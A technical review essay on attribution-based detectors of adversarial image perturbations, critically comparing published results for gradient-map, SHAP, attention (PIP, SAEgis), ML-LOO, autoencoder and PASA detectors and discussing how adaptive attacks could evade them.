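Zhang and colleagues write that a classifier trained on strong perturbations fails on mild ones. Their table seems to label its rows by training strength, which would mean the reverse. A figure in an anonymous conference draft of the same paper, *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018), confirms the written description, with training strength on the horizontal axis and test strength on the vertical axis.

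The result also makes sense, because a detector trained only on large disturbances can put its boundary anywhere between them and the clean images, so a mild disturbance may fall on the clean side. Training on mild disturbances forces the boundary close to the clean images, and larger disturbances usually fall beyond it.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. On the mildest FGSM images, accuracy was 0.89 for a detector trained at that strength and 0.58 for one trained at the strongest. The ImageNet results are less regular. For FGSM, a detector trained at the highest of three strengths scored 0.60 at the lowest. For the iterative $L_2$ attack, however, training at the lowest strength generalised worse, scoring 0.69 at the highest, while training at the highest scored 0.79 at the lowest. Training on mild perturbations is therefore a reasonable default, but I don't think it always works best.

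None of this contradicts the paper's conclusion that detectors trained on strong adversaries do well on weak ones, because "strong" there refers to the type of attack. Zhang and colleagues report that detectors trained on iterative attacks recognised FGSM images well, while detectors trained on FGSM did worse on iterative attacks. For that comparison, they gave each attack the smallest budget that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

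An attacker chooses both the method and the size of the change to the image, and has good reason to make the smallest change that works. A detector's most relevant accuracy is therefore its accuracy at the lowest attack strength that still fools the target classifier. Its headline accuracy is often measured at a higher strength.

### Does the gradient map stop a joint attack?

Zhang and colleagues knew that trained detectors are fragile, because they had broken one themselves. Against their simpler detector they ran a joint attack that divides each step between the two targets:

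$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(x' + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J_F(x') + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J_D(x')\big]\Big)$$

$J_F$ is the target classifier's loss for the true label, $J_D$ is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial", and $\sigma$ sets how much of each step goes to fooling the detector. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against a detector that had caught 99% of oblivious attacks.

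They then claim that existing attacks of this kind do not apply directly to the detector that also reads the gradient map. They give little explanation, but the obstacle is presumably the following. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient map. The detector's loss depends on the image both directly and through the map, so by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J_D = \frac{\partial J_D}{\partial x} + H(x)\,\frac{\partial J_D}{\partial g}$$

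where $H(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Because their ReLU network is linear within small regions, $H(x)$ is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who runs the usual code gets nothing from the second term, and the attack proceeds as if changing the image could not change the map.

That prevents the standard attack from accounting for the map, but it doesn't by itself make the detector robust. The map does change as the image moves from one linear region to the next, and an attacker can get useful second derivatives by replacing the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. The first term still works as before. Zhang and colleagues report no joint attack on the full detector, with or without second derivatives, so we don't know how hard it is to evade. I put little weight on the claim, because the simpler version failed so completely and because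 Carlini and Wagner found that testing a detector with an obvious loss function often makes it look more robust than it is.

### SHAP signatures

A map can also score neurons instead of pixels. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) computes attribution scores for the neurons in the target classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It uses SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with every neuron at its average value and switches them one at a time to their actual values. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in the output when that neuron is switched, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP software approximates this average because there are far too many orders to try them all.

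The method scores each neuron for every class, not just the predicted one. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes therefore produces 640 numbers, which Fidel and colleagues call the image's signature. They feed this signature to a small fully connected network that outputs "clean" or "adversarial".

An example from Fidel and colleagues suggests why a detector could recognise an adversarial image without seeing the original. They altered a picture of a car so that the classifier labelled it "cat". The signatures of clean cars share five distinctive rows, and those of clean cats share a cluster of high scores elsewhere. The altered car's signature kept two of the car rows and gained part of the cat cluster, a mixture that is unusual among clean images of either class. When the researchers projected all the CIFAR-10 signatures onto a plane, the clean images formed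 ten clusters, one per class, and the adversarial images formed an eleventh.

Across all attacks, the detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test it on unknown attacks, Fidel and colleagues trained it on all but one attack and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each attack. The AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST.

This looks like much better transfer than Zhang, Yang and colleagues found, but the test was easier. Fidel and colleagues left one combination of algorithm and distance measure out of training at a time. When PGD with an $L_2$ limit was the unknown attack, for example, the training set could still include PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit and the closely related BIM. They also deliberately varied the attacks' settings so that the training set covered many strengths. This is sensible and probably explains a good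 part of the result, but the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on an attack unlike any in its training set.

I'm less sure that SHAP has much to do with it. Only one layer of weights lies between these neurons and the class scores, so each score is a weighted sum of the 64 activations. In a weighted sum, switching neuron $i$ from its average $\bar{a}_i$ to its actual value $a_i$ changes the score of class $j$ by the same amount whatever the other neurons are doing. If SHAP explains the class scores, the Shapley value is therefore simply

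$$\phi_{ij} = w_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting neuron $i$ to class $j$. The 640 numbers are then the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by constants. If SHAP explains the probabilities instead, the softmax complicates the formula, but the 64 activations still determine everything. The natural comparison would be the same detector trained on the activations themselves. Fidel and colleagues do list an earlier detector that reads internal activations, with an average accuracy of 0.87, but its attacks and its measure of success were different.

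The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work, remarking that adapting an attack to its detector is not trivial because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. But for class scores, the same formula reduces this computation to a weighted sum, which is as differentiable as the rest of the network. An attacker could replace the SHAP software with the formula and run ordinary gradient descent.

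### Attention patterns in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. It has no fixed list of classes, so there is no single class score to attribute. But its attention layers compute how much weight to give each part of the input when generating each word, and these weights can serve as a rough substitute for an attribution map. They show where the model drew information from, but not how much each part changed the answer.

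*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on these attention weights. Attention depends on the question as well as the image, which would make maps from different users hard to compare. PIP therefore asks the model a second question unrelated to the user's, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. The detector uses only the attention from the first generated word to the image. Yes/no questions gave more regular attention patterns than questions about numbers or other matters.

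The main experiment used InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model represents an image as 32 tokens and has 32 layers. PIP keeps the strongest attention weight for each token in each layer, which gives 1,024 numbers per image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attacked 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, on the attention patterns of the clean and adversarial images. Checking a new image requires one extra run of the model.

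On other COCO images, PIP caught 96.5% of adversarial images and rejected 1% of clean ones. A decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90.2%, but rejected 15% of clean images.

Trained only on PGD images, the detector also caught 97.8% of Carlini-Wagner images on COCO. Across four versions of InstructBLIP, each with its own trained detector, PIP caught 98% to 100% of images from Attack-Bard, an attack that other researchers had used against commercial chatbots without access to their internals. It also rejected between 4% and 11% of the clean images.

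Transfer to milder perturbations was poor, as it had been for gradient maps. The true positive rate fell to 82.8% at a budget of 4/255 and to 38.2% at 2/255. The problem may be somewhat less severe than this, because Zhang, Xie and colleagues count every attacked image as adversarial, whether or not the attack changed the model's answer, and some of the mildest attacks may have failed.

Switching from COCO to ImageNet photographs made PIP raise more false alarms. It still caught 93.8% of PGD images, but it rejected 10% of clean ones, ten times the rate on COCO. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the attacks used in training and testing, because their COCO results also show a 10% false alarm rate for an attack on the model's image encoder. But false alarms are errors on clean images, so changing the attack can't affect their rate if the detector and the clean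 images stay the same. The COCO figures for the encoder attack are identical to the ImageNet ones in every column, so a copying error seems likely. In their later experiment with three probe questions, the false alarm rate was 1.2% on COCO and 5.7% on ImageNet, whichever attack they used.

The three-question version rejects an image only when enough of the three detectors flag it. It nearly halved the false alarms on ImageNet but lowered the true positive rate for PGD from 93.8% to 90.3%. The rule required two detectors on COCO and all three on ImageNet, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of picture users will send.

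PIP's evaluation includes no adaptive attack. Such an attack should be easier to write than one against a gradient map, because the model computes its attention weights while producing the answer, so the attacker needs only first derivatives. The attacker would add a term to the loss that pushes the attention pattern for "Is there a clock?" towards those the classifier labels clean. Keeping the probe question secret might help, but only if images whose patterns look clean for one question don't usually look clean for others. The regularity that makes PIP work gives some reason to doubt that.

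*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests PIP against newer attacks and offers an alternative called SAEgis, which uses the model's internal activations instead of attention. It passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild them using only a few features at a time from a long list. SAEgis picks the 256 features that respond more to adversarial images than to clean ones, counts how many of them an incoming image activates, and rejects the image if the count is too high.

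The experiments used ordinary photographs and medical images. When training and test images came from the same collection, PIP, SAEgis and a simple comparison of average activations all did well. When the collections differed, PIP missed noticeably more attacks, and the simple comparison's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from nearly 100% to about 70%. A version of SAEgis that combines three layers kept both precision and true positive rate above 90% in most cases.

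The size of that advantage is uncertain. Each test set had only 100 clean and 100 adversarial images. The threshold was meant to reject 2% of clean images but was set using only 100 of them, so it depended on the two or three highest counts. The layers and the number of features were chosen using preliminary tests of transfer from photographs to medical images, which the main experiments also measure.

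SAEgis coped less well with a change of attack than with a change of images. Its standard single-layer form, which reads the layer where image information enters the language model, performed much worse when the features came from an older attack and the test images from a newer one. Features from the first layer of the vision encoder still performed well, but an operator who had seen only the older attack would have had no obvious reason to choose that layer.

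## Measuring how attribution scores are spread

A trained detector has to be trained on examples of attacks before it can recognise them. *ML-LOO*, by Puyudi Yang, Jianbo Chen and colleagues, starts with a simpler measure, the spread of the attribution scores in each map, and adds training only because that single number is too weak on its own. Yang, Chen and colleagues had noticed that attribution scores tend to vary more from pixel to pixel in an adversarial image than in a clean one. They claim that most adversarial images have a wider spread than an arbitrary clean image, not just a wider spread than their own originals. A detector needs this stronger claim because it has no original to compare against.

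### From a map to an interquartile range

The simplest version of the detector uses the leave-one-out map for the predicted class, in which a negative score means that blanking a value made the classifier more confident. The detector computes the interquartile range (IQR) of the scores,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75}(\phi(x)) - Q_{0.25}(\phi(x))$$

where $Q_{0.75}$ and $Q_{0.25}$ are the 75th and 25th percentiles, and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold.

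Two invented maps with eight scores each show what this measures. In each map, the 25th percentile is the second-lowest score and the 75th is the sixth-lowest.

| Map | Scores, lowest first | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | IQR | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | -0.12, -0.06, -0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

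In the clean map, the decision depends almost entirely on one pixel, while in the adversarial map many pixels matter a little and some count against the label. The IQR is 15 times larger for the adversarial map, but the standard deviation is larger for the clean map because the single score of 0.40 dominates it. The IQR doesn't depend on the size of that score or of any other in the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which include the bright spots a person would look at first. The IQR mostly measures how much the classifier depends on pixels that normally make little difference.

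Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their median) on CIFAR-10. Both worked, but the IQR did slightly better against all three attacks tested. Integrated gradients gave weaker results than leave-one-out maps. *PASA* (2024) used the IQR of integrated gradients as a baseline and measured its average AUC at only 0.51 on one CIFAR-10 network.

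### The high-confidence problem

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. For images that only just cross a boundary, the softmax function accounts for a good part of the effect. Suppose there are two classes, the predicted class has probability $p$, and blanking pixel $i$ reduces its lead in score by a small amount $\delta_i$. Then

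$$\phi_i(x) \approx p(1-p)\,\delta_i$$

With a lead of 0.4, $p$ is 0.60 and the multiplier $p(1-p)$ is 0.24. With a lead of 10, the multiplier is 0.000045. The same changes in score therefore produce a spread about 5,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident.

This is why the output-layer version fails on high-confidence adversarial images. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a large $\kappa$ produces an image whose wrong label scores far above the others, so its map is as flat as that of a confidently classified clean image. Yang and colleagues concede that the IQR has this weakness, which other researchers had already found in an earlier detector.

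The formula also casts some doubt on the successes with low-confidence images. If a wide spread mostly means that the classifier is unsure, an operator could run the classifier once, read $p$, and reject every image below some confidence threshold, without computing a map. Yang and colleagues compare ML-LOO with three other detectors, but not with this rule.

### Adding hidden neurons

Their solution is to compute a map for neurons inside the network as well. If $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, its leave-one-out score for pixel $i$ is

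$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

Each neuron has its own map and its own IQR. Because some neurons have much larger activations than others, a logistic regression learns how to weight the spreads:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - \sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(\phi_{f_n}(x))\big)}$$

This is the full version of ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out). It is a supervised detector because fitting the weights $w_n$ and the constant $b$ requires adversarial images.

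Yang and colleagues reason that because a high-confidence adversarial image starts out almost identical to its original and ends up firmly in another class, its internal representation must drift away from the original's gradually, layer by layer. Activations in the middle layers may therefore still be ambiguous when the output no longer is. Another, more mundane reason may be that hidden activations don't pass through the softmax, so the multiplier $p(1-p)$ doesn't flatten their maps. The raw class scores don't pass through the softmax either, so a leave-one-out map of those scores would have been a useful comparison.

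### How many forward passes?

Including the hidden neurons adds no runs of the classifier, since each run computes all of them anyway. The number of runs depends on the image size, because ML-LOO blanks each colour value separately. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,073 forward passes, one for each of its 3,072 altered copies and one for the original. A 224 by 224 colour photograph requires 150,529.

Al Bared and Nassar (*Segmentation Fault*, 2021) reimplemented the detector to alter whole pixels instead of individual colour values, which cuts the number of altered copies to 1,024 per CIFAR-10 image. A batch of 128 images still took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, or roughly half a second per image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels and usually goes through a larger network.

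They reduced the computation by blanking a patch of similar neighbouring pixels at a time. One segmentation method divided their sample images into 79 to 98 patches, cutting the number of passes more than tenfold. With thousands of hidden neurons, AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.86 for FGSM and from 0.98 to 0.95 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The IQR ignores the few most important pixels, so it makes sense that it doesn't require a score for every pixel. Yang and colleagues suggest blanking only a random sample of pixels as another way to reduce computation.

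### Detection at low false positive rates

For each attack, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They trained the detector on 1,000 of the adversarial images and their originals, and tested it on the other 1,000 pairs. The next table gives some of the results. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes, and DenseNet is a deeper network than the ResNet they used.

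| Images and network | Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 82% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
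| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

Every AUC in the table is above 0.95, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate ranges from 96% down to 7%. The AUC averages the share of attacks caught over all false positive rates, and rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight.

Comparing detectors by AUC can therefore be misleading. LID, an earlier detector, estimates the local dimension of the hidden activations. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, its AUC is 0.990, close to ML-LOO's 0.995, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches 55% of the attacks while ML-LOO catches 86%. With DenseNet, a detector that measures how far the activations lie from those typical of each class has a lower AUC than ML-LOO (0.966 against 0.977) but catches more attacks at the same false positive rate (48% against 33%).

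The last row of the table may belong to a different attack. For CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, the paper prints the same 48 numbers for the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD and FGSM as for JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary attack, so one set must be a copying error. The numbers look more like the ResNet results for the second group, so the 7% is probably for JSMA. The point holds without this row, since the other rows show the same gap between AUC and low-rate detection.

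ML-LOO's AUC on MNIST rounds to 1.000 for all six attacks, but this may have little to do with attribution. About four-fifths of the pixels in a typical digit are black. If the classifier receives black as zero, blanking those pixels changes nothing, so more than three-quarters of the scores are exactly zero and the IQR is zero too. An attack that brightens much of the background makes the IQR nonzero, but simply counting black pixels might detect that attack just as well.

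### What the alarms are worth

Suppose an operator checks a million images, of which 1 in 1,000 is adversarial, using a detector that catches 86% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

| | Images | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 860 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Of the 10,850 alarms, 860 are correct, or about 8%. At a detection rate of 7%, 70 alarms would be correct, under 1% of the total, because there would still be 9,990 false ones. A false positive rate of 10%, at which Yang and colleagues report catching over 95% of images from most attacks, would produce 99,900 false alarms.

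Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person looks at each rejected image, the detector could be very useful, because it reduces a million images to about 11,000 and misses only 140 of the attacks. If the system refuses the images without review, nearly 10,000 legitimate users get an error.

For half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%. The experiment can't measure a rate that low, because 0.09% of its 1,000 clean test images is less than one image. Even the 1% threshold depends on only about ten images, so the true false positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

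The false positive rate would probably also be higher in deployment. The test used only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but a deployed system also receives clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Many of those lie close to a decision boundary, so they are likely to have wide spreads.

### Varying the attacker's confidence

To test whether attribution scores for hidden neurons help detect high-confidence adversarial images, Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on adversarial images with mixed levels of confidence. They varied $\kappa$ from 1 to 29 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255 for PGD. They then tested each detector on low-confidence, mixed and high-confidence images from the same attack. All the experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet.

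| Test images | Carlini-Wagner: AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | PGD: AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 0.767 | 9% |
| Mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 0.953 | 60% |
| High confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 0.996 | 89% |

ML-LOO had a higher AUC than the other three detectors in every row of the table. The high-confidence images, which were meant to be the hard case, were the easiest to detect, and the low-confidence ones became the hardest. A detector trained only on low-confidence Carlini-Wagner images had caught 86% of them.

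A plausible explanation is that a low-confidence adversarial image has an abnormally wide spread at the output but a nearly normal one in the hidden layers, while a high-confidence image shows the reverse pattern. A logistic regression gives each neuron one fixed weight. If the training images range from low to high confidence, the spread at the output is no longer a reliable sign of an attack, so the regression relies on the hidden neurons and misses images that barely affect them. A more flexible classifier, or separate detectors for low- and high-confidence images, might do better.

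The mixed Carlini-Wagner test is the most informative in the paper because Yang and colleagues chose its settings to give the adversarial images roughly the same distribution of confidence as the clean ones, so a detector can't succeed by measuring confidence alone. ML-LOO has an AUC of 0.840 on this test, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the other detectors tested, so the spread of attribution scores does provide some information beyond confidence. However, ML-LOO still misses three-quarters of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

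### Attacks missing from the training set

For the transfer test, Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested it on five others. The Boundary attack, which the earlier results also cover, uses only the classifier's labels and searches for a small $L_2$ change. Yang and colleagues say the test covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they report figures only for CIFAR-10 with ResNet.

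| Tested on | AUC, trained on the same attack | AUC, trained on Carlini-Wagner | Detected at 1% false positives, same attack | Detected at 1%, Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 0.994 | 92% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 0.992 | 89% | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.984 | 46% | 45% |
| PGD, mixed budgets | 0.953 | 0.879 | 60% | 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.796 | 82% | 4% |

The PGD comparison uses mixed budgets because one rival detector has identical figures in the mixed-budget and transfer tests, which suggests that both tests used the same images.

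The detector transfers well to DeepFool and the Boundary attack, which leave the image near the decision boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does when $\kappa$ is zero. It transfers badly to PGD and FGSM, which often push the image well past the boundary. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack can detect unknown attacks, even ones with an $L_\infty$ limit, but this is hard to accept for FGSM. At a false positive rate of 1%, ML-LOO detected 4% of FGSM images, no more than any of the three other detectors tested. At 5%, it detected 14%, while the others detected 17% to 22%.

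### An independent replication

The reimplementation by Al Bared and Nassar mostly gave lower results. They used a different CIFAR-10 network with 89% test accuracy and replaced the logistic regression with XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. The table compares their AUCs with those of Yang and colleagues for ResNet.

| Attack | IQR of the predicted class only | IQRs of all ten classes | IQRs of 3,810 neurons | Yang and colleagues |
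| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| PGD | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| DeepFool | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.994 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

The single number works well against the Carlini-Wagner attack and much less well against the others. Adding neurons usually helps. The drop for DeepFool may be noise, because another table in the paper gives 0.84 for what looks like the same experiment.

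Al Bared and Nassar mixed three perturbation budgets, which makes detection harder. Some of their attacks also failed. In a sample batch at the smallest budget, the classifier still labelled 41% of the FGSM images correctly. If the test counted those images as adversarial, they would have lowered the AUC unfairly. The replication suggests that an AUC of 0.99 depends on favourable conditions, but for these reasons it doesn't refute the original figures. Al Bared and Nassar are wary of assuming that every attack widens the spread.

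### Attacking ML-LOO directly

The 2020 conference version of *ML-LOO* adds an adaptive attack by its own authors. The attacker knows the detector's parameters and minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2 + c_1 L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x') + c_2 \max\Big(\sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{SD}(\phi_{f_n}(x')) - \tau,\; 0\Big)$$

The second term pushes the image towards a wrong label, and the third penalises a wide spread. Yang and colleagues used the standard deviation (SD) in the third term even when attacking the IQR version, on the grounds that the IQR isn't differentiable. They increased $c_2$ until the detector, with its threshold set for 5% false positives, no longer flagged the image, and then checked whether the label was still wrong. The results are for CIFAR-10 with ResNet.

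| Detector | Fools the classifier | Fools the detector | Fools both | Average $L_2$ change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | n/a | n/a | 0.31 |
| SD at the output only | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO with SD | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO with IQR | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The output-layer detector is almost useless against this attacker. Using the hidden neurons makes evasion harder and more than triples the size of the attacker's change to the image. But the change is still hard to see, because an $L_2$ change of 1.07 over 3,072 colour values is typically about 5 brightness levels out of 255 per value.

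The lower success rate against the IQR version probably reflects a weak attack more than a robust detector. For nearly every image, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the scores of two particular pixels, so the gradient of the IQR is the difference between the gradients of those two scores. An attacker could use that gradient directly, or average over pixels near each percentile to make it less erratic, instead of targeting the standard deviation as a proxy for the IQR.

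Nobody outside the team appears to have published an adaptive attack on ML-LOO, so 36% is best read as a minimum. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, weakened four other detectors with a single general-purpose attack, but did not try it on ML-LOO.

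Even a 36% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several images and needs only one to work. If the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of five will fool both the classifier and the detector.

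## Detectors fitted to clean images only

A detector trained on one attack can fail to detect nearly all examples of another, as ML-LOO did with FGSM after training on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, attribute this weakness to the training set-up, because attackers with the same perturbation budget can use widely different strategies. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* adds that defenders cannot train against an attack until they know about it, and that they end up maintaining many detectors.

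The alternative is anomaly detection, in which the detector learns the normal range of some measurement from clean images and rejects any image that falls outside it. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that requires no adversarial samples and no knowledge of the target classifier, although it compares images with text prompts instead of using attribution maps.

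The drawback of fitting a detector only to clean images is that they don't show how adversarial images will differ from them. If the designer picks a measurement that attacks don't disturb, more clean data won't reveal the mistake.

### One autoencoder per class

Ko and Lim apply anomaly detection to gradient maps using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on maps from clean images of the digit 3 should reconstruct a typical map for that digit well and an unusual one badly.

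They collect the maps of all training images that the classifier labels $c$, and train an autoencoder $g_c$ to minimise the reconstruction loss over that collection. The loss then serves as the detector score for a new image:

$$s(x) = L\big(g_c(\phi(x)),\, \phi(x)\big), \qquad c = C(x)$$

The detector rejects the image if $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau_c$ for that class. Ko and Lim don't give a formula for $L$, but the usual choice is the mean squared difference between the map and its reconstruction.

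The experiment uses only MNIST. The target classifier is a small convolutional network with over 98% test accuracy, and each autoencoder compresses the 784 values of a map into 64. The autoencoder ends in a ReLU, so it can't output negative numbers, but a raw gradient map usually contains many. Ko and Lim don't mention taking absolute values or rescaling the maps first. If they did neither, every negative entry adds to the reconstruction error, however well the autoencoder is trained.

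The next table gives the AUC, averaged over the ten classes, for three of the six budgets they tested.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | FGSM | PGD | PGD with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.3 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

The same ten autoencoders, fitted without any adversarial images, produced all these results. The clean test set was also fair, since it included the digits that the classifier gets wrong. As with the trained detectors, the mildest perturbations are the hardest to detect. For FGSM at 0.05, the paper's text gives an average AUC above 95%, but its table gives 0.93.

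Ko and Lim also compare their accuracy with that of four earlier detectors and come first or second each time. This comparison is weaker, because they took the earlier detectors' figures from a separate publication and accuracy depends on the mix of adversarial and clean images. Their test set for PGD at 0.3 had 69,823 adversarial images and 10,000 clean ones, so a detector that labelled every image adversarial would have been 87% accurate.

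It is unclear whether the method would work on photographs. MNIST digits are centred and have about 6,000 training examples per class, so their maps should be similar. The same design would need about 19 million weights per autoencoder for 224 by 224 colour photographs, and 1,000 autoencoders for ImageNet. The averages also don't show differences between classes, and an attacker who can choose which wrong label the classifier gives will choose the one with the weakest autoencoder. Ko and Lim did not test any attack designed to lower the reconstruction error.

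### Adding noise and measuring the change

*PASA*, by Dipkamal Bhusal and colleagues, learns a normal range for how an image reacts to noise. It adds random Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the incoming image and measures two changes, one in the class scores and one in the integrated-gradients map:

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x+\eta) - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the detector sums the absolute differences, over all classes for $\delta_1$ and over all pixel values for $\delta_2$. Bhusal and colleagues measured both quantities on 5,000 clean images per dataset and chose thresholds that gave false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on held-out clean images.

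The noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 times the image's brightness range for MNIST, 0.15 times for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.35 times for ImageNet. For an image that uses the full range, that is about 1, 38 and 89 brightness levels out of 255. The mildest attack in the experiments changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels, so on MNIST the noise is much weaker than this attack, while on photographs it is much stronger.

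Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level by testing a series of values on a validation set that included adversarial images and keeping the best one. The thresholds come from clean images alone, but the noise level depends on known attacks.

The paper also gives conflicting versions of the decision rule. In one place PASA rejects an image if either measurement fails its threshold, and in another it accepts an image if either one passes. If each threshold alone gives 5% false positives, the first rule would reject between 5% and 10% of clean images, and the second at most 5%.

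Bhusal and colleagues argue mathematically that the change in the map is proportional to the change in the class score. They derive this from a single-layer network, but it is false even there. In the two-pixel classifier from earlier, with cat weights (2, -1), adding the noise (0.01, 0.02) changes the integrated-gradients map by (0.02, -0.02) but leaves the cat score unchanged, because 0.02 - 0.02 = 0. For a linear classifier, both changes also depend only on the noise and the weights, not on the image.

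### Results by dataset and attack strength

For each test, Bhusal and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified clean images and 1,000 adversarial ones, and they repeated the sampling ten times. The table gives PASA's AUC at the lowest and highest of four $L_\infty$ budgets, 8/255 and 64/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a single budget of 0.15.

| Images and network | FGSM, 8 / 64 | PGD, 8 / 64 | BIM, 8 / 64 | Carlini-Wagner |
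| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.63 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.81 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.51 / 0.83 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.95 |

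On every dataset except MNIST, PASA performed better, averaged over all attacks, than the four other detectors that Bhusal and colleagues ran. But much of its success comes from large perturbations, such as those with a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, which a person would normally notice. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, at a budget of 8/255 and with the threshold set for 1% false positives, PASA detected 23% of FGSM images, 13% of PGD images and 3% of BIM images.

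On ImageNet with ResNet at 8/255, the detector's AUC is 0.97 for PGD and 0.37 for BIM, which is worse than guessing. This gap is surprising for a detector that is supposed to work against any attack. In these experiments, PGD differs from BIM mainly in starting from a random point and taking 40 steps instead of 10.

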